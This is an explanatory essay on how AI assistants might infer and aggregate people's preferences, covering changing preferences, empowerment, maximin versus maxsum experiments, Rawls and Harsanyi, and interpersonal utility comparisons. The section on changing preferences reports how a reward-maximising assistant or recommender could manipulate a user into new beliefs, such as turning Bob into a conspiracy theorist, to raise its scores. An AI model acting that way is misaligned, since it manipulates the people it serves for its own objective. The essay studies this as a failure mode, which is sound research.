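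This argument works best for things, like the scorpion, that threaten nearly all of a person's aims. It helps less with a job that pays more but takes someone away from her children, because the assistant would need to know how she weighs the pay against time with them. Chains of reasons also have to end somewhere. In a passage that de Font-Reaulx quotes, Hume observed that a man exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. An assistant still has to learn these basic values from behaviour, which is ambiguous. It must also know what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether it should help someone smoke if she wants to only because she thinks smoking is harmless. He has a formula for the calculation but hasn't tested it on real people's values.

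### When an assistant changes what people want

In an assistance game, the reward parameter θ stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change over time, partly in response to what the machine does. They use θ for a person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, and each state of mind has its own way of scoring events. The designer must then decide whether to use the scores from the person's past, present or future state of mind.

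Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob would score seeing them at −100. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who scores each later viewing at +100. If the assistant stops, he returns to his original state of mind. An assistant that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, so over any period longer than two steps, it does best by showing him conspiracy theories all the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have this kind of objective.

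A designer could instead have the assistant keep to Bob's initial scores. This protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would think differently after a break from them. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that a patient endorsed on the first day but would otherwise have come to question.

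Education and manipulation can't be told apart from the scores alone. The mathematics would be identical if the assistant were introducing Bob to opera, which he expected to hate and came to love. Counting only the sceptical Bob's opinion, on the grounds that the assistant created the other one, would therefore rule out the opera too. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which scores count, and found that each either rewarded objectionable influence or was so cautious that the assistant would often do nothing.

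Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar worry with a different argument. They define overriding a person's preferences as putting her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those preferences badly, as a manipulative advertisement does. A machine that is slightly unsure what she wants can gain by overriding her preferences if it can turn her into someone easier to satisfy. But the definition has no natural baseline, so failing to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding them.

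Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of how to do it. In their example, a woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. A good friend might remind her of what she said and then respect her decision, or might refuse a little longer if she had asked them to. Neither response is provably best, but most people would find both acceptable. An assistant that influenced her worries without telling her, until she no longer wanted to be healthy, would be much harder to defend, however satisfied she ended up.

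### Are preferences the right target?

Even if all of these problems had better solutions, a more basic objection would remain. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that satisfying preferences shouldn't be an assistant's ultimate aim. Zhi-Xuan also led the work on the assistant that infers goals from words and actions together, so the objection comes from someone who sees a use for inference.

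They argue that preferences are a poor summary of what people value. A woman may visit her mother out of love, duty or guilt, and a ranking that puts the visit above an evening at home leaves out the reason. Some values may also have no common scale. If she can't say whether friendship or her career matters more, there may be no number in her head to report. They also argue that utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so it treats a wish to read a friend's diary the same way as a wish for tea.

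They propose that assistants should meet standards suited to their social role, which everyone with a stake should help negotiate. People already expect this of each other in many jobs. A good barman tries to give customers what they want, but he stops serving someone who is about to drive home, and he doesn't coax sober customers into wanting a fourth drink. Standards like these could rule out the assistant's influence on Bob without anyone having to decide which Bob's scores count.

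Role standards can't replace preference inference, though. A barman can learn from them when to stop pouring, but not whether the customer would like beer or wine. The people who negotiate the standards will also want different things, so their disagreements will reappear in the negotiation. The proposal is more convincing as a limit on how an assistant uses its estimate of what someone wants, and as a reason not to judge good service by that estimate alone.

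### Helping without guessing the goal

The main alternative to inferring preferences is empowerment, in which the assistant tries to increase how much the person's actions affect what happens next. It measures this control as the mutual information between her action and a later state of the world:

empowerment = H(later state) − H(later state, given her action)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The first term is large if many different things could happen. The second is small if her action determines which of them happens.

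Suppose a drinks machine has four buttons and the guest is equally likely to press any of them. If each button reliably pours a different drink, she has 2 bits of empowerment. If two buttons pour tea and two pour coffee, she has 1 bit. If every button pours a drink at random, she has none, because her choice doesn't affect the result. An assistant that repairs the faulty machine raises her empowerment from 0 to 2 bits without knowing what she wants to drink.

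This quantity is hard to calculate outside small worlds, because the assistant has to consider everything that could follow from each action. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues instead estimated the person's influence using a network trained to distinguish the futures that followed an action from futures drawn at random. Their method did better than earlier empowerment methods on artificial test problems, and also worked in Overcooked, which had been too complex for those methods.

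Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Code assistants often write too much, and the programmer has to delete the code that doesn't match her intention. They trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where she has a decision to make. The training used only existing text, with no ratings from people. In a small user study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative and accepted a larger share of its suggestions, although it made fewer of them. Programming suits the method because a programmer can easily reject a suggestion and usually knows what she wants to build.

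Empowerment is most useful early in a task, when the person could have any of many goals and the same step would help with most of them. The assistant that boiled water before knowing whether its guest wanted tea or coffee was helping in this way. Empowerment also removes one reason for influencing people, since the assistant gains nothing by steering them toward goals that are easier to satisfy.

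But more control doesn't always benefit a person. A guest who can choose between eight herbal teas she dislikes has up to 3 bits of empowerment, while one whose only option is the coffee she loves has none. People also give up options on purpose. The walker who takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop doesn't want an assistant to put a doughnut within reach, and the woman who told her assistant to refuse fast food was asking for less control over her future meals. Achieving almost anything rules out other options, so at some point an assistant has to stop keeping options open and help the person finish.

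Empowerment also faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. It depends only on the guest's actions and their results, so it is the same for a guest who always takes the best drink and one who always takes the worst, even though more control helps the first and harms the second. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore assumes that people will use their extra control well. This is often safer than guessing what they want, but it can fail when someone is confused, addicted or mistaken about the consequences.

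Maximizing one person's empowerment can also leave other people worse off. Suppose two housemates share a car and each could drive to any of four places. If the assistant serves only one of them, it will give her the keys, which gives her 2 bits of control but leaves the other stuck at home. If it counts both people's empowerment, it no longer ignores the second housemate, but it still can't tell who should have the car, because each would gain the same 2 bits from the keys even if one has a hospital appointment and the other has nowhere to go.

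## What do people think a helper should do when recipients want different things?

An assistant that serves two people can know exactly what each of them wants and still not know what to do. If one housemate needs the car for a hospital appointment and the other has nowhere to go, the choice is easy. It is harder when both have a reasonable claim and every option suits one of them better. The assistant then needs a rule for turning their utilities into one decision. One way to look for one is to ask people what they would do in the assistant's place.

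In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked participants to imagine that they managed a hotel and had to choose which of four drinks to serve to both guests in a room, Archie and Ben. The guests had already told the manager how much they enjoyed each drink. Participants saw these answers as numbers, so they didn't have to infer anything about the guests.

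### Four rules for one drink

Gates and colleagues considered four rules that earlier researchers had used to describe fair or efficient choices. Each rule gives every drink a score and picks the drink with the highest one. If A is Archie's enjoyment of a drink and B is Ben's, the scores are:

- maximax: the larger of A and B;
- maxsum: A + B;
- maximin: the smaller of A and B;
- inequality aversion: A/(A + B) × B/(A + B).

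The inequality-aversion score multiplies the two guests' shares of the total. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the shares are equal.

In the paper's main example the drinks are cups of different colours, but names make the numbers easier to follow.

| Drink | Archie | Ben | Maximax | Maxsum | Maximin | Inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | **0.245** |
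| Tea | 5 | 8 | 8 | 13 | **5** | 0.237 |
| Juice | 4 | 11 | 11 | **15** | 4 | 0.196 |
| Cocoa | 12 | 2 | **12** | 14 | 2 | 0.122 |

Each rule leads to a different drink. Water is the most equal choice, although both guests would enjoy tea more. Archie would love cocoa, but Ben would get almost nothing from it. The closest choice is between tea and juice. Serving tea instead of juice gives Archie one more unit and Ben three fewer.

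### Inferring the rule from the choices

Most sets of drinks don't separate the rules this clearly. A drink with a high minimum also tends to please the guests about equally, and a drink that one guest loves tends to have a high total. So a participant who serves tea might be following maximin, or might care about equality but not enough to serve water.

To distinguish between the rules, Gates and colleagues gave each participant 20 sets of drinks. In four, each rule gave a different best drink, as in the example. In another four, all the drinks had the same total, and in four more, they all had the same minimum. The remaining eight were random.

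The researchers then worked back from the choices with a maximum-entropy model, which has the same form as the noisy-rational formula:

P(drink) ∝ exp(w₁ × maximax + w₂ × maxsum + w₃ × maximin + w₄ × inequality aversion)

The researchers first divided each score by the best score for that rule in the set, which gives tea 0.67 for maximax, 0.87 for maxsum, 1 for maximin and 0.97 for inequality aversion. For each participant, they then looked for the weights that made the 20 choices most probable, given that the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. This is preference inference applied to the helper, since the weights describe what the participant wants for other people.

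A single choice is weak evidence of what a participant cares about. Under the model, someone who cares only about the minimum serves tea 33% of the time, compared with 29% for someone who cares only about equality, 26% for someone who cares only about the total and 23% for someone who cares only about the happiest guest. But 20 choices that each favoured maximin (the minimum) over maxsum (the total) by 33 to 26 would together favour maximin by more than 100 to 1.

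These percentages also show that the model can't represent anyone who follows a rule reliably, because its weights must add up to 1. It often fits a consistent person best by putting all the weight on the rule that best explains her choices, even if she also cares about something else. A weight of 1 for maximin is therefore good evidence that maximin fits best, but weaker evidence that the other rules play no part.

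### What the participants chose

The first experiment had five versions, each with 33 to 36 people recruited online in the United States. In the basic version, Gates and colleagues compared the participants' choices with 10,000 simulated experiments in which everyone chose at random. For each principle, they calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the real choices scored higher than the random ones. The z-score was 19.7 for maximin, 11.2 for maxsum and 10.9 for inequality aversion. For maximax, the choices were no better than random. Under their model, maximin best described 83% of the participants, and maxsum best described 3%.

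Three other versions replaced the human manager with a robot and asked participants what they would like it to serve. Maximin had the highest z-score in all three. It best described 63% of participants when the guests' relationship was not stated, 71% when the guests were described as strangers and 83% when they were described as friends. With only about 35 participants per group, the apparent drop to 63% could easily be chance, and the researchers found no significant difference between the five versions.

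In the fifth version, the participant was one of the two guests but didn't know which. Maxsum did much better here, with a z-score of 8.7 compared with 7.8 for maximin, and concern for equality disappeared. When the researchers fitted a single set of weights to all participants' answers, maximin got 0.52 and maxsum got 0.48. In the four versions where participants chose for others, the same calculation gave maximin a weight of 1.

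The participants' explanations also changed. Those who chose for others tended to use words such as "fair" and "balanced". Those who might receive either guest's drink were more likely to treat the choice as a gamble, and one remarked that "one of us might as well be very happy". Nobody would actually drink anything or lose money, which may have made gambling more attractive.

Weights fitted to half the participants' choices on half the sets also predicted the other participants' choices on the other sets. In the basic version, the predictions were correct 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For participants who didn't know which guest they were, the predictions were correct 60% of the time.

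### Serving a second and third drink

An assistant in a household makes many decisions for the same people, so it could compensate one of them later. If the manager serves tea twice, Archie's total is 10 and Ben's is 16. If she serves juice and then cocoa, Archie gets 16 and Ben gets 13. The lower total rises from 10 to 13, although each round on its own violates maximin.

In their second experiment, Gates and colleagues asked 24 people to serve two drinks from each set and 21 people to serve three. When the researchers treated each drink as a separate decision, maximin best described 58% of participants for the first of two drinks and 46% for the second. When they added up each guest's enjoyment across both drinks, maximin best described 87%. Participants seem to have kept a rough running total, and they didn't simply serve one guest's favourite and then the other's.

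The results for three drinks were harder to interpret. Maximin still best described 71% of people, but the weights predicted the exact combination of drinks only 11% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. There are 20 ways to choose three drinks from four kinds when the order doesn't matter, and participants had to add up the numbers themselves.

A third experiment removed most of the arithmetic. Another 60 people saw the combined totals for two or three drinks and made a single choice from six options. Maximin best described 90% of those who saw totals for two drinks and 83% of those who saw totals for three. The predictions were right 72% and 61% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy was therefore probably low in the second experiment because the sums were difficult.

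An assistant should therefore remember how earlier compromises turned out. If it picks the best compromise afresh each evening, both people may end up worse off than if it let them take turns.

### Rawls and the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He called this the original position and said that people in it were behind a veil of ignorance. As *Cultural theory and political philosophy* explains, Rawls assumed that they would be cautious. Anyone might end up in the worst place, so they would arrange society to make that place as good as possible.

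This reasoning leads to Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The principle comes second to equal basic liberties, so Rawls didn't propose maximin as a complete theory of justice.

The economist John Harsanyi started from the same position and reached a different rule. Suppose a guest has an equal chance of being Archie or Ben. Her expected enjoyment is 6.5 from tea and 7.5 from juice, so if she maximises expected utility she will choose juice. With equal chances, expected utility is the total divided by the number of people, so choosing behind the veil is the same as choosing by maxsum. *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues that maximin would lead to absurd decisions. In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York must choose between a tedious, badly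 paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, which she can take only if she catches a plane. The plane might crash, so if she judges each option by its worst outcome, she has to take the bad job, however unlikely a crash is.

The example is a convincing objection to maximin as a rule for taking risks, but less clearly one to maximin as a rule for sharing things out. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called these "two very different things" and said that his reasons for the sharing rule didn't depend on the rule for risk. He had given one such reason in *A Theory of Justice*: people must be able to keep to the agreement after the veil lifts, and this is hardest for those who turn out to be at the bottom. The traveller accepts a small risk to get a better job for herself, whereas when a manager serves juice, Archie is made worse off for Ben's enjoyment.

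In the drinks example, Harsanyi's view counts both guests' enjoyment equally, and Rawls's rule gives the better-off guest no weight. Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* defends a position in between, on which everyone counts but the relatively worse-off count for more. On this view, tea is better than juice only if a unit of enjoyment counts more than three times as much for the worse-off guest as for the better-off one. Participants who served tea may have agreed with Rawls, or may just have weighted the worse-off guest heavily.

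### Two versions of the veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested Rawls's idea by having people choose a rule for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields, some much richer than others. In most of the studies, participants believed the other three members were human. An assistant could help either the players in the poorest fields or those in the richest, where it would collect the most trees in total. Participants chose between these two rules, expecting a bonus that depended on their own harvest.

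Some participants knew which field they had, and the others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing theirs. In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. The odds ratios ranged from 2.2 to 9.3. Most people behind the veil chose this rule.

The two studies compared the veil with different conditions, so this result doesn't contradict Gates and colleagues' finding that the veil moved people away from maximin. Weidinger and colleagues compared it with knowing one's own field, which tempts people in rich fields to choose the rule that helps themselves. The veil removes that temptation. Gates and colleagues compared it with having no stake in the outcome, so the veil had no selfish interest to remove and instead gave participants a chance of winning the better drink. An assistant has no stake in the outcome either, so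 the uninvolved manager is probably the closer model for it, with the people it serves as the guests.

Weidinger and colleagues also checked whether people stood by their choice, by giving each participant a new field after the harvest and asking them to choose again. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a rich field and would have gained by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. Many in the comparison group had presumably chosen the rule because it helped them, which would explain why they dropped it. Among people who had chosen behind the veil to collect the most trees and now had a poor field, only 29% kept to their choice. This is some evidence for Rawls's idea that people can live with a rule that protects the worst-off,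 although the second choice was hypothetical.

People may choose such rules out of fairness or out of caution, and the evidence conflicts. According to *Economics of the community mechanism*, Kameda and colleagues found that people who chose maximin when dividing money among others also tended to choose lotteries with the best worst outcome for themselves. In the first study by Weidinger and colleagues, however, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations explained 51%. This comparison is tilted toward fairness, because a person's explanation of a choice is bound to match that choice better than her answers to a general questionnaire about risk.

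The wording of the rules may matter as much as the veil. The veil had no clear effect in the fifth study, where the rules were called "Principle A" and "Principle B" and participants saw only charts of the results. In the other studies, the description of one rule referred to the "most disadvantaged" players, which may have prompted people to think about fairness.

### Other impartial choosers

Gates and colleagues compare their results with four earlier studies in which people divided things among others with nothing to gain themselves. In one, from 1984, Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two recipients. When the recipients needed the fruit for a vitamin, 82% of participants chose the maximin division, but only 28% did when the recipients had different tastes, while 35% chose maxsum in that case.

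In the version about tastes, one recipient hated avocados and valued grapefruit twice as highly as the other recipient, who liked both fruits equally. If a grapefruit is worth 1 to her, giving her all 12 and the other recipient all the avocados produces utilities of 12 and 6. The maximin division moves four grapefruit to the other recipient, so that each has a utility of 8. Many participants evidently saw no injustice in giving someone more of a fruit she particularly liked.

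The choice of drinks is also a matter of taste, yet participants chose maximin. Gates and colleagues suggest that this is because each grapefruit given to one person is one fewer for the other, while both guests get the same drink. This is plausible, but comparing the two studies can't confirm it, because they also differed in many other ways. For example, Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked each person one question per scenario, and Gates and colleagues asked 20.

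Training in economics may matter too. Engelmann and Strobel found in 2004 that people often chose the option with the largest total. When Fehr, Naef and Schmidt repeated the study with students from outside economics, far fewer did. In 2007, Herreiner and Puppe found that some participants cared about equality even when it helped nobody. In one problem, many divided four items so that three people each got 45, although another division would have given them 48, 60 and 52. The participants had to work out the totals themselves, so some may have missed the better division. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), which reuses these problems, still describes equality as a significant predictor of what people judge to be fair.

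The researchers' questions probably explain part of the difference. Hosseini and Khanna, like Herreiner and Puppe, studied fair division, and asking people for the fairest division encourages them to look for equal shares. Gates and colleagues avoided the word "fair" and asked participants which drink they would like to serve.

*Reducing variance or helping the poorest?* (Ueshima and Kameda, 2021) gives more direct evidence about equality. In the study, 36 students in Tokyo made 48 choices about real payments to three strangers. One option always had a larger total, and the other had a higher minimum and a more equal spread. The students chose the more equal option more often. The difference in the minimum influenced the path of the mouse cursor more than the difference in spread did, starting about half a second after the options appeared. However, the screen listed the minimum, the spread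 and the total on separate lines, while people dividing things in everyday life would have to work these out.

People show concern for the worst-off across several tasks and at least three countries, and they often accept a smaller total to help them. How much they give up depends on what is at stake, whether the recipients need it and how the researchers frame the question. The drinks experiment found an unusually strong preference for maximin, so a designer shouldn't assume that it carries over to other kinds of decision.

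### Higher prices, worse outcomes and more people

Gates and colleagues deliberately chose difficult trade-offs, such as 5 and 5 against 4 and 8. They expect that nearly everyone would prefer 4 and 80 to 4 and 4, though maximin alone ranks them equally because the minimum is the same. (A common amendment, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person.) Maximin is harder to defend when the choice is 5 and 5 against 4 and 80, because it picks 5 and 5 however much the better-off person loses. None of the 20 sets could test this, because no drink had a total above 16. The experiment therefore can't show how much the better-off guest would have to lose before people stopped favoring the worse-off one.

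Every drink also gave both guests some enjoyment, but an assistant will sometimes have to share out something unpleasant, such as a night shift or a repair bill. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 68 people decide who should endure a painful cold-pressor test, which usually means holding a hand in ice water. The choice might be between one person for 60 seconds and three people for 40 seconds each. Under maximin, the three people should take the test, because nobody then suffers for more than 40 seconds. Under maxsum, the one person should take it, because the total is 60 seconds rather than 120.

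Participants chose to spare the one person on 59% of trials, and did so more often as that person's share of the pain grew. The best-fitting model combined concern for the worst-off person with concern for the total harm, and included a threshold for how much harm to one person a participant found acceptable. It fitted much better than models that used only one of the two concerns. People therefore tend to favour the worst-off when sharing out harm as well, but they seem to balance this against the total.

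The number of recipients could matter even more. Gates and colleagues expect their result to hold for three people but don't know about larger groups. Suppose a hundred guests share a meal. Ninety-nine of them value one menu at 12 and the last guest values it at 2, while everybody values a second menu at 3. Maximin picks the second menu, so one guest's taste overrides the wishes of the other 99. Maxsum has the opposite fault, because a large majority with mild preferences can outweigh someone who will be miserable.

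*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (June 2026) warns that averaging the preference data companies use to train language models can hide what a minority wants. It also finds that people attach conditions to their wishes, for instance that an AI system shouldn't do something by default but may do it on request. Neither a comparison of two answers nor a table of drinks captures such conditions. The fitted weights have a similar problem. In the basic robot version, a third of participants followed some rule other than maximin, and a robot programmed with the most popular rule would not do what they wanted.

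### From what people choose to what an assistant should do

Even a perfectly reliable finding about what people choose wouldn't settle what an assistant should do. Gates and colleagues say that decision-makers shouldn't necessarily copy people's intuitions. If Harsanyi is right, people who insist on maximin are making a mistake, and an assistant that learned from them would repeat it. Weidinger and colleagues offer a slightly better reason for following people's choices, because many of their participants stood by the rule they had chosen when it no longer benefited them. But they too say that such evidence can only inform the decision.

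Rawls's authority doesn't settle the question either, because he meant the difference principle for the distribution of income and wealth and for the design of organisations, as *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes. That paper proposes extending the principle to all inequalities that AI systems affect. Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* claims more narrowly that egalitarian norms apply to AI systems when they help to shape the basic structure of society. A system that decides who gets a loan or a welfare payment might help to shape that structure, but one that chooses a drink for two hotel guests does not.

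For small, shared choices like the drinks, the evidence supports a modest default in which the assistant avoids options that leave one person much worse off, unless the others would gain a great deal, and makes up for a disappointment next time. The assistant should drop this default if the people it serves agree on another rule. For example, two friends may be happy to let whoever cares more decide, and these experiments give no reason for an assistant to stop them.

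An assistant may not have the numbers it needs to apply even this default. The hotel manager could see that Archie's 5 was less than Ben's 8. An assistant that infers utilities from behaviour can't assume that different people's utilities are on the same scale, and if it asks people instead, they may not answer honestly.

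## Can inferred preferences be compared and added across people?

An assistant has one cup of tea left and plenty of coffee. It wants to give the tea to whichever of two people, Archie or Ben, would gain more from it. It has seen Archie choose tea over coffee 90% of the time and Ben 60% of the time, but these records don't show that Archie would gain more.

In the noisy-rational model, we can infer from these records only the product of b and the difference in utility between tea and coffee. That product is 2.2 for Archie and 0.4 for Ben. Watching more choices would make our estimates of the two products more precise, but it wouldn't separate b from the difference in utility. Ben may be nearly indifferent, or he may badly want tea and choose erratically because he is tired. If b is 2.2 for Archie and 0.1 for Ben, tea is worth one unit more than coffee to Archie and four units more to Ben,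 so Ben should get it.

With one user, the scale of the inferred preferences doesn't affect which choice is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are best. An assistant that serves only Ben should bring him tea whether he values it 0.4 or 4 units more than coffee, provided it measures the inconvenience of a wait or a question in the same units. When an assistant adds preferences across two users, the scale used for each person affects how much that person's preferences count.

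Designers often settle this without noticing. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual model sets b to 1 for everyone. Someone who chooses erratically, such as a child or a person who finds the screen hard to read, then counts for less. Estimating b for each person would help, but the survey notes that this requires a calibration task where the researchers already know what each outcome is worth to the person. Paying Archie and Ben £10 for each correct answer would put them on the same scale only if £10 is worth the same to both, which is the kind of thing the assistant was trying to find out.

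*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) learns a different reward function for each type of user and has the same problem of scale. To address it, the paper replaces the raw rewards with predicted choice probabilities, so Archie's preference for tea counts as 0.9 and Ben's as 0.6. This keeps everyone's values between 0 and 1, but still treats how consistently someone chooses an option as how strongly they prefer it. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) studies a planner whose own choice probabilities are a weighted average of everyone else's. If this planner weighted Archie and Ben equally and had to serve them the same drink, it would serve coffee a quarter of the time, although both prefer tea.

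### What each rule needs to know

An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one person gains more, or is better off, than another. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a ticket to a Mozart concert that he can't attend and deciding which friend to give it to. If he wants it to go to the friend who would enjoy it most, he has to compare how much each would gain, but not how well off they are. If he wanted to help the worst-off friend, he would need only the second comparison.

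Maxsum therefore needs differences in welfare between options to be comparable across people, and maximin needs levels of welfare to be comparable. The choice between tea and juice in the hotel example shows why. In the table, the guests' numbers change, but each guest's ranking of the drinks stays the same.

| Change to the numbers | Tea (Archie, Ben) | Juice (Archie, Ben) | Maxsum picks | Maximin picks |
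|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 8 | 4, 11 | Juice | Tea |
| Subtract 6 from all of Ben's | 5, 2 | 4, 5 | Juice | Juice |
| Squeeze the top of both scales, so 11 becomes 8.5 | 5, 8 | 4, 8.5 | Tea | Tea |
| Multiply all of Archie's by 4 | 20, 8 | 16, 11 | Tea | Juice |

Subtracting 6 from each of Ben's utilities wouldn't change any of his choices. Multiplying Archie's utilities by 4 wouldn't change his choices either, if his b were divided by 4. An assistant that knows the guests only from their choices can't tell these rows from the original, so it can't apply either rule.

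Kenneth Arrow, one of the founders of social choice theory, thought that comparisons between people had no meaning. He proved that no method of combining people's rankings alone meets five apparently reasonable conditions when there are three or more options. The method must work for any set of preferences, produce a complete and consistent ranking, and put one option above another if everybody prefers it. It must also rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and must not simply follow one person's preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if the assistant also knows how strongly each person prefers one option to another, relative to that person's other preferences. The noisy-rational model provides only this kind of information.

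Either kind of interpersonal comparison removes the impossibility. Maximin meets all five conditions if levels are comparable, and maxsum meets them if differences are comparable. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this richer information the most promising escape from Arrow's result. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that conditions much like Arrow's lead to maxsum if only differences are comparable and the rule must treat everyone alike.

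Knowing more doesn't settle which rule to use, though. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Gevers assumed that both levels and differences are comparable. They added two conditions: people who don't care about a decision shouldn't affect it, and someone who will be best off anyway shouldn't always get their way. The only rules left were leximin, which is maximin with a way of breaking ties, and rules that agree with maxsum except possibly when totals are equal. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, adds that even with both kinds of comparison, the feasible rules can't address a range of questions about how welfare is distributed. The inequality-aversion rule from the hotel experiment needs still more information, because it uses each guest's share of the total, which is meaningless unless zero is the same level of welfare for both.

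Harsanyi thought that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's utility. He suggested that people's tastes differ because of their upbringing, experience and genes. So a single function could, in principle, give anyone's utility from their circumstances and psychological characteristics. People make a rough guess at this function when they decide who would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He expected these guesses to be least accurate for people from very different cultures, and wondered whether anyone could judge how much enthusiasts for an obscure kind of abstract art really enjoyed it.

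An assistant could make the same kind of guess, but it couldn't check it using people's choices alone. Archie can choose between tea and coffee, but he can't choose between being Archie with tea and being Ben with tea. Some comparisons are still easy. In an example from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, one person finds a mask inconvenient and another would become severely ill without that precaution. The illness should clearly count for more, but the paper argues that any such judgment needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide.

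### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises, which concern gambles as well as certain outcomes:

- each person's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities;
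- the overall ranking, which for an assistant is the one it acts on, obeys the same axioms;
- if one option is at least as good for everybody as another, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

From these premises it follows that the overall ranking must maximise a weighted sum:

overall utility = w₁ × (Archie's utility) + w₂ × (Ben's utility)

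Roughly, the third premise means that overall utility can depend only on the two men's utilities. The other premises mean that halving the chance of a benefit halves its value, both for a person and overall. Only a weighted sum meets both conditions. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) emphasises that the weights must also stay the same in every situation. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the third premise still lead to something close to a weighted sum.

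The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Multiplying Archie's utilities by 10 and dividing his weight by 10 leaves the sum unchanged, so giving both men a weight of 1 may favour either of them, depending on how their utilities are scaled. Harsanyi's argument from behind the veil of ignorance supports equal weights, but anyone choosing behind the veil would still have to know how Archie's utilities compare with Ben's. Greaves accepts that, without such comparisons, the theorem supports only a weighted sum.

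Greaves is less persuaded by another objection, from Sen and John Weymark. They argue that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles, which may differ from how well their lives go. For example, someone who refuses a risky bet on a better drink might just dislike risk. She replies that before decision theory, nobody had said precisely what it means for one improvement in well-being to be twice as large as another, so Harsanyi was entitled to use gambles to define it.

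The premises can conflict with fairness. Suppose Archie and Ben would gain equally from the last cup of tea, and both have a weight of 1. If giving it to Archie is as good as giving it to Ben, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is just as good as either. Many people would say the toss is better because it gives both a chance. Greaves notes that critics have questioned whether an overall ranking should obey the theory's axioms, even if each person's own ranking does.

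### Ways to put people on one scale

The simplest remedy is to ask people to rate each option on the same scale, as in the hotel experiment. Ratings can supply both levels and differences, but only if Archie's 8 means the same as Ben's. A simpler scale has two grades, acceptable and unacceptable. If Archie and Ben each approve the drinks they rated 5 or more, tea wins because only tea is acceptable to both. The assistant no longer has to interpret an 8, but it still assumes that both men mean the same thing by "acceptable", and it can't tell that Archie would love cocoa.

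Another approach is to set each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, then add up the scores. With all four hotel drinks, juice scores 1.11, cocoa 1.00, tea 0.89 and water 0.22, so the assistant serves juice. If the hotel runs out of cocoa, tea becomes Archie's best option, and its score for him rises from 0.22 to 1. Tea now totals 1.57 and juice 1.50, so the assistant switches from juice to tea because cocoa is unavailable, even though it wasn't going to serve cocoa. This breaks Arrow's condition that a choice between two options should depend only on those two. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that such methods refute a narrow version of the claim that fair choices require comparisons between people, but that a revised version survives.

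Normalising the range also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. In the example of two housemates who share a car, having the car would score 1 both for the one with a hospital appointment and for the one with nowhere to go. A designer can reduce this problem by measuring the range over everything that might happen to a person, so that a missed appointment takes up much more of the scale than a missed drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further objection about expensive tastes. If one person is content with cheap food and another only with caviar, the method treats them as equally well off when both get what they want, which isn't obviously fair.

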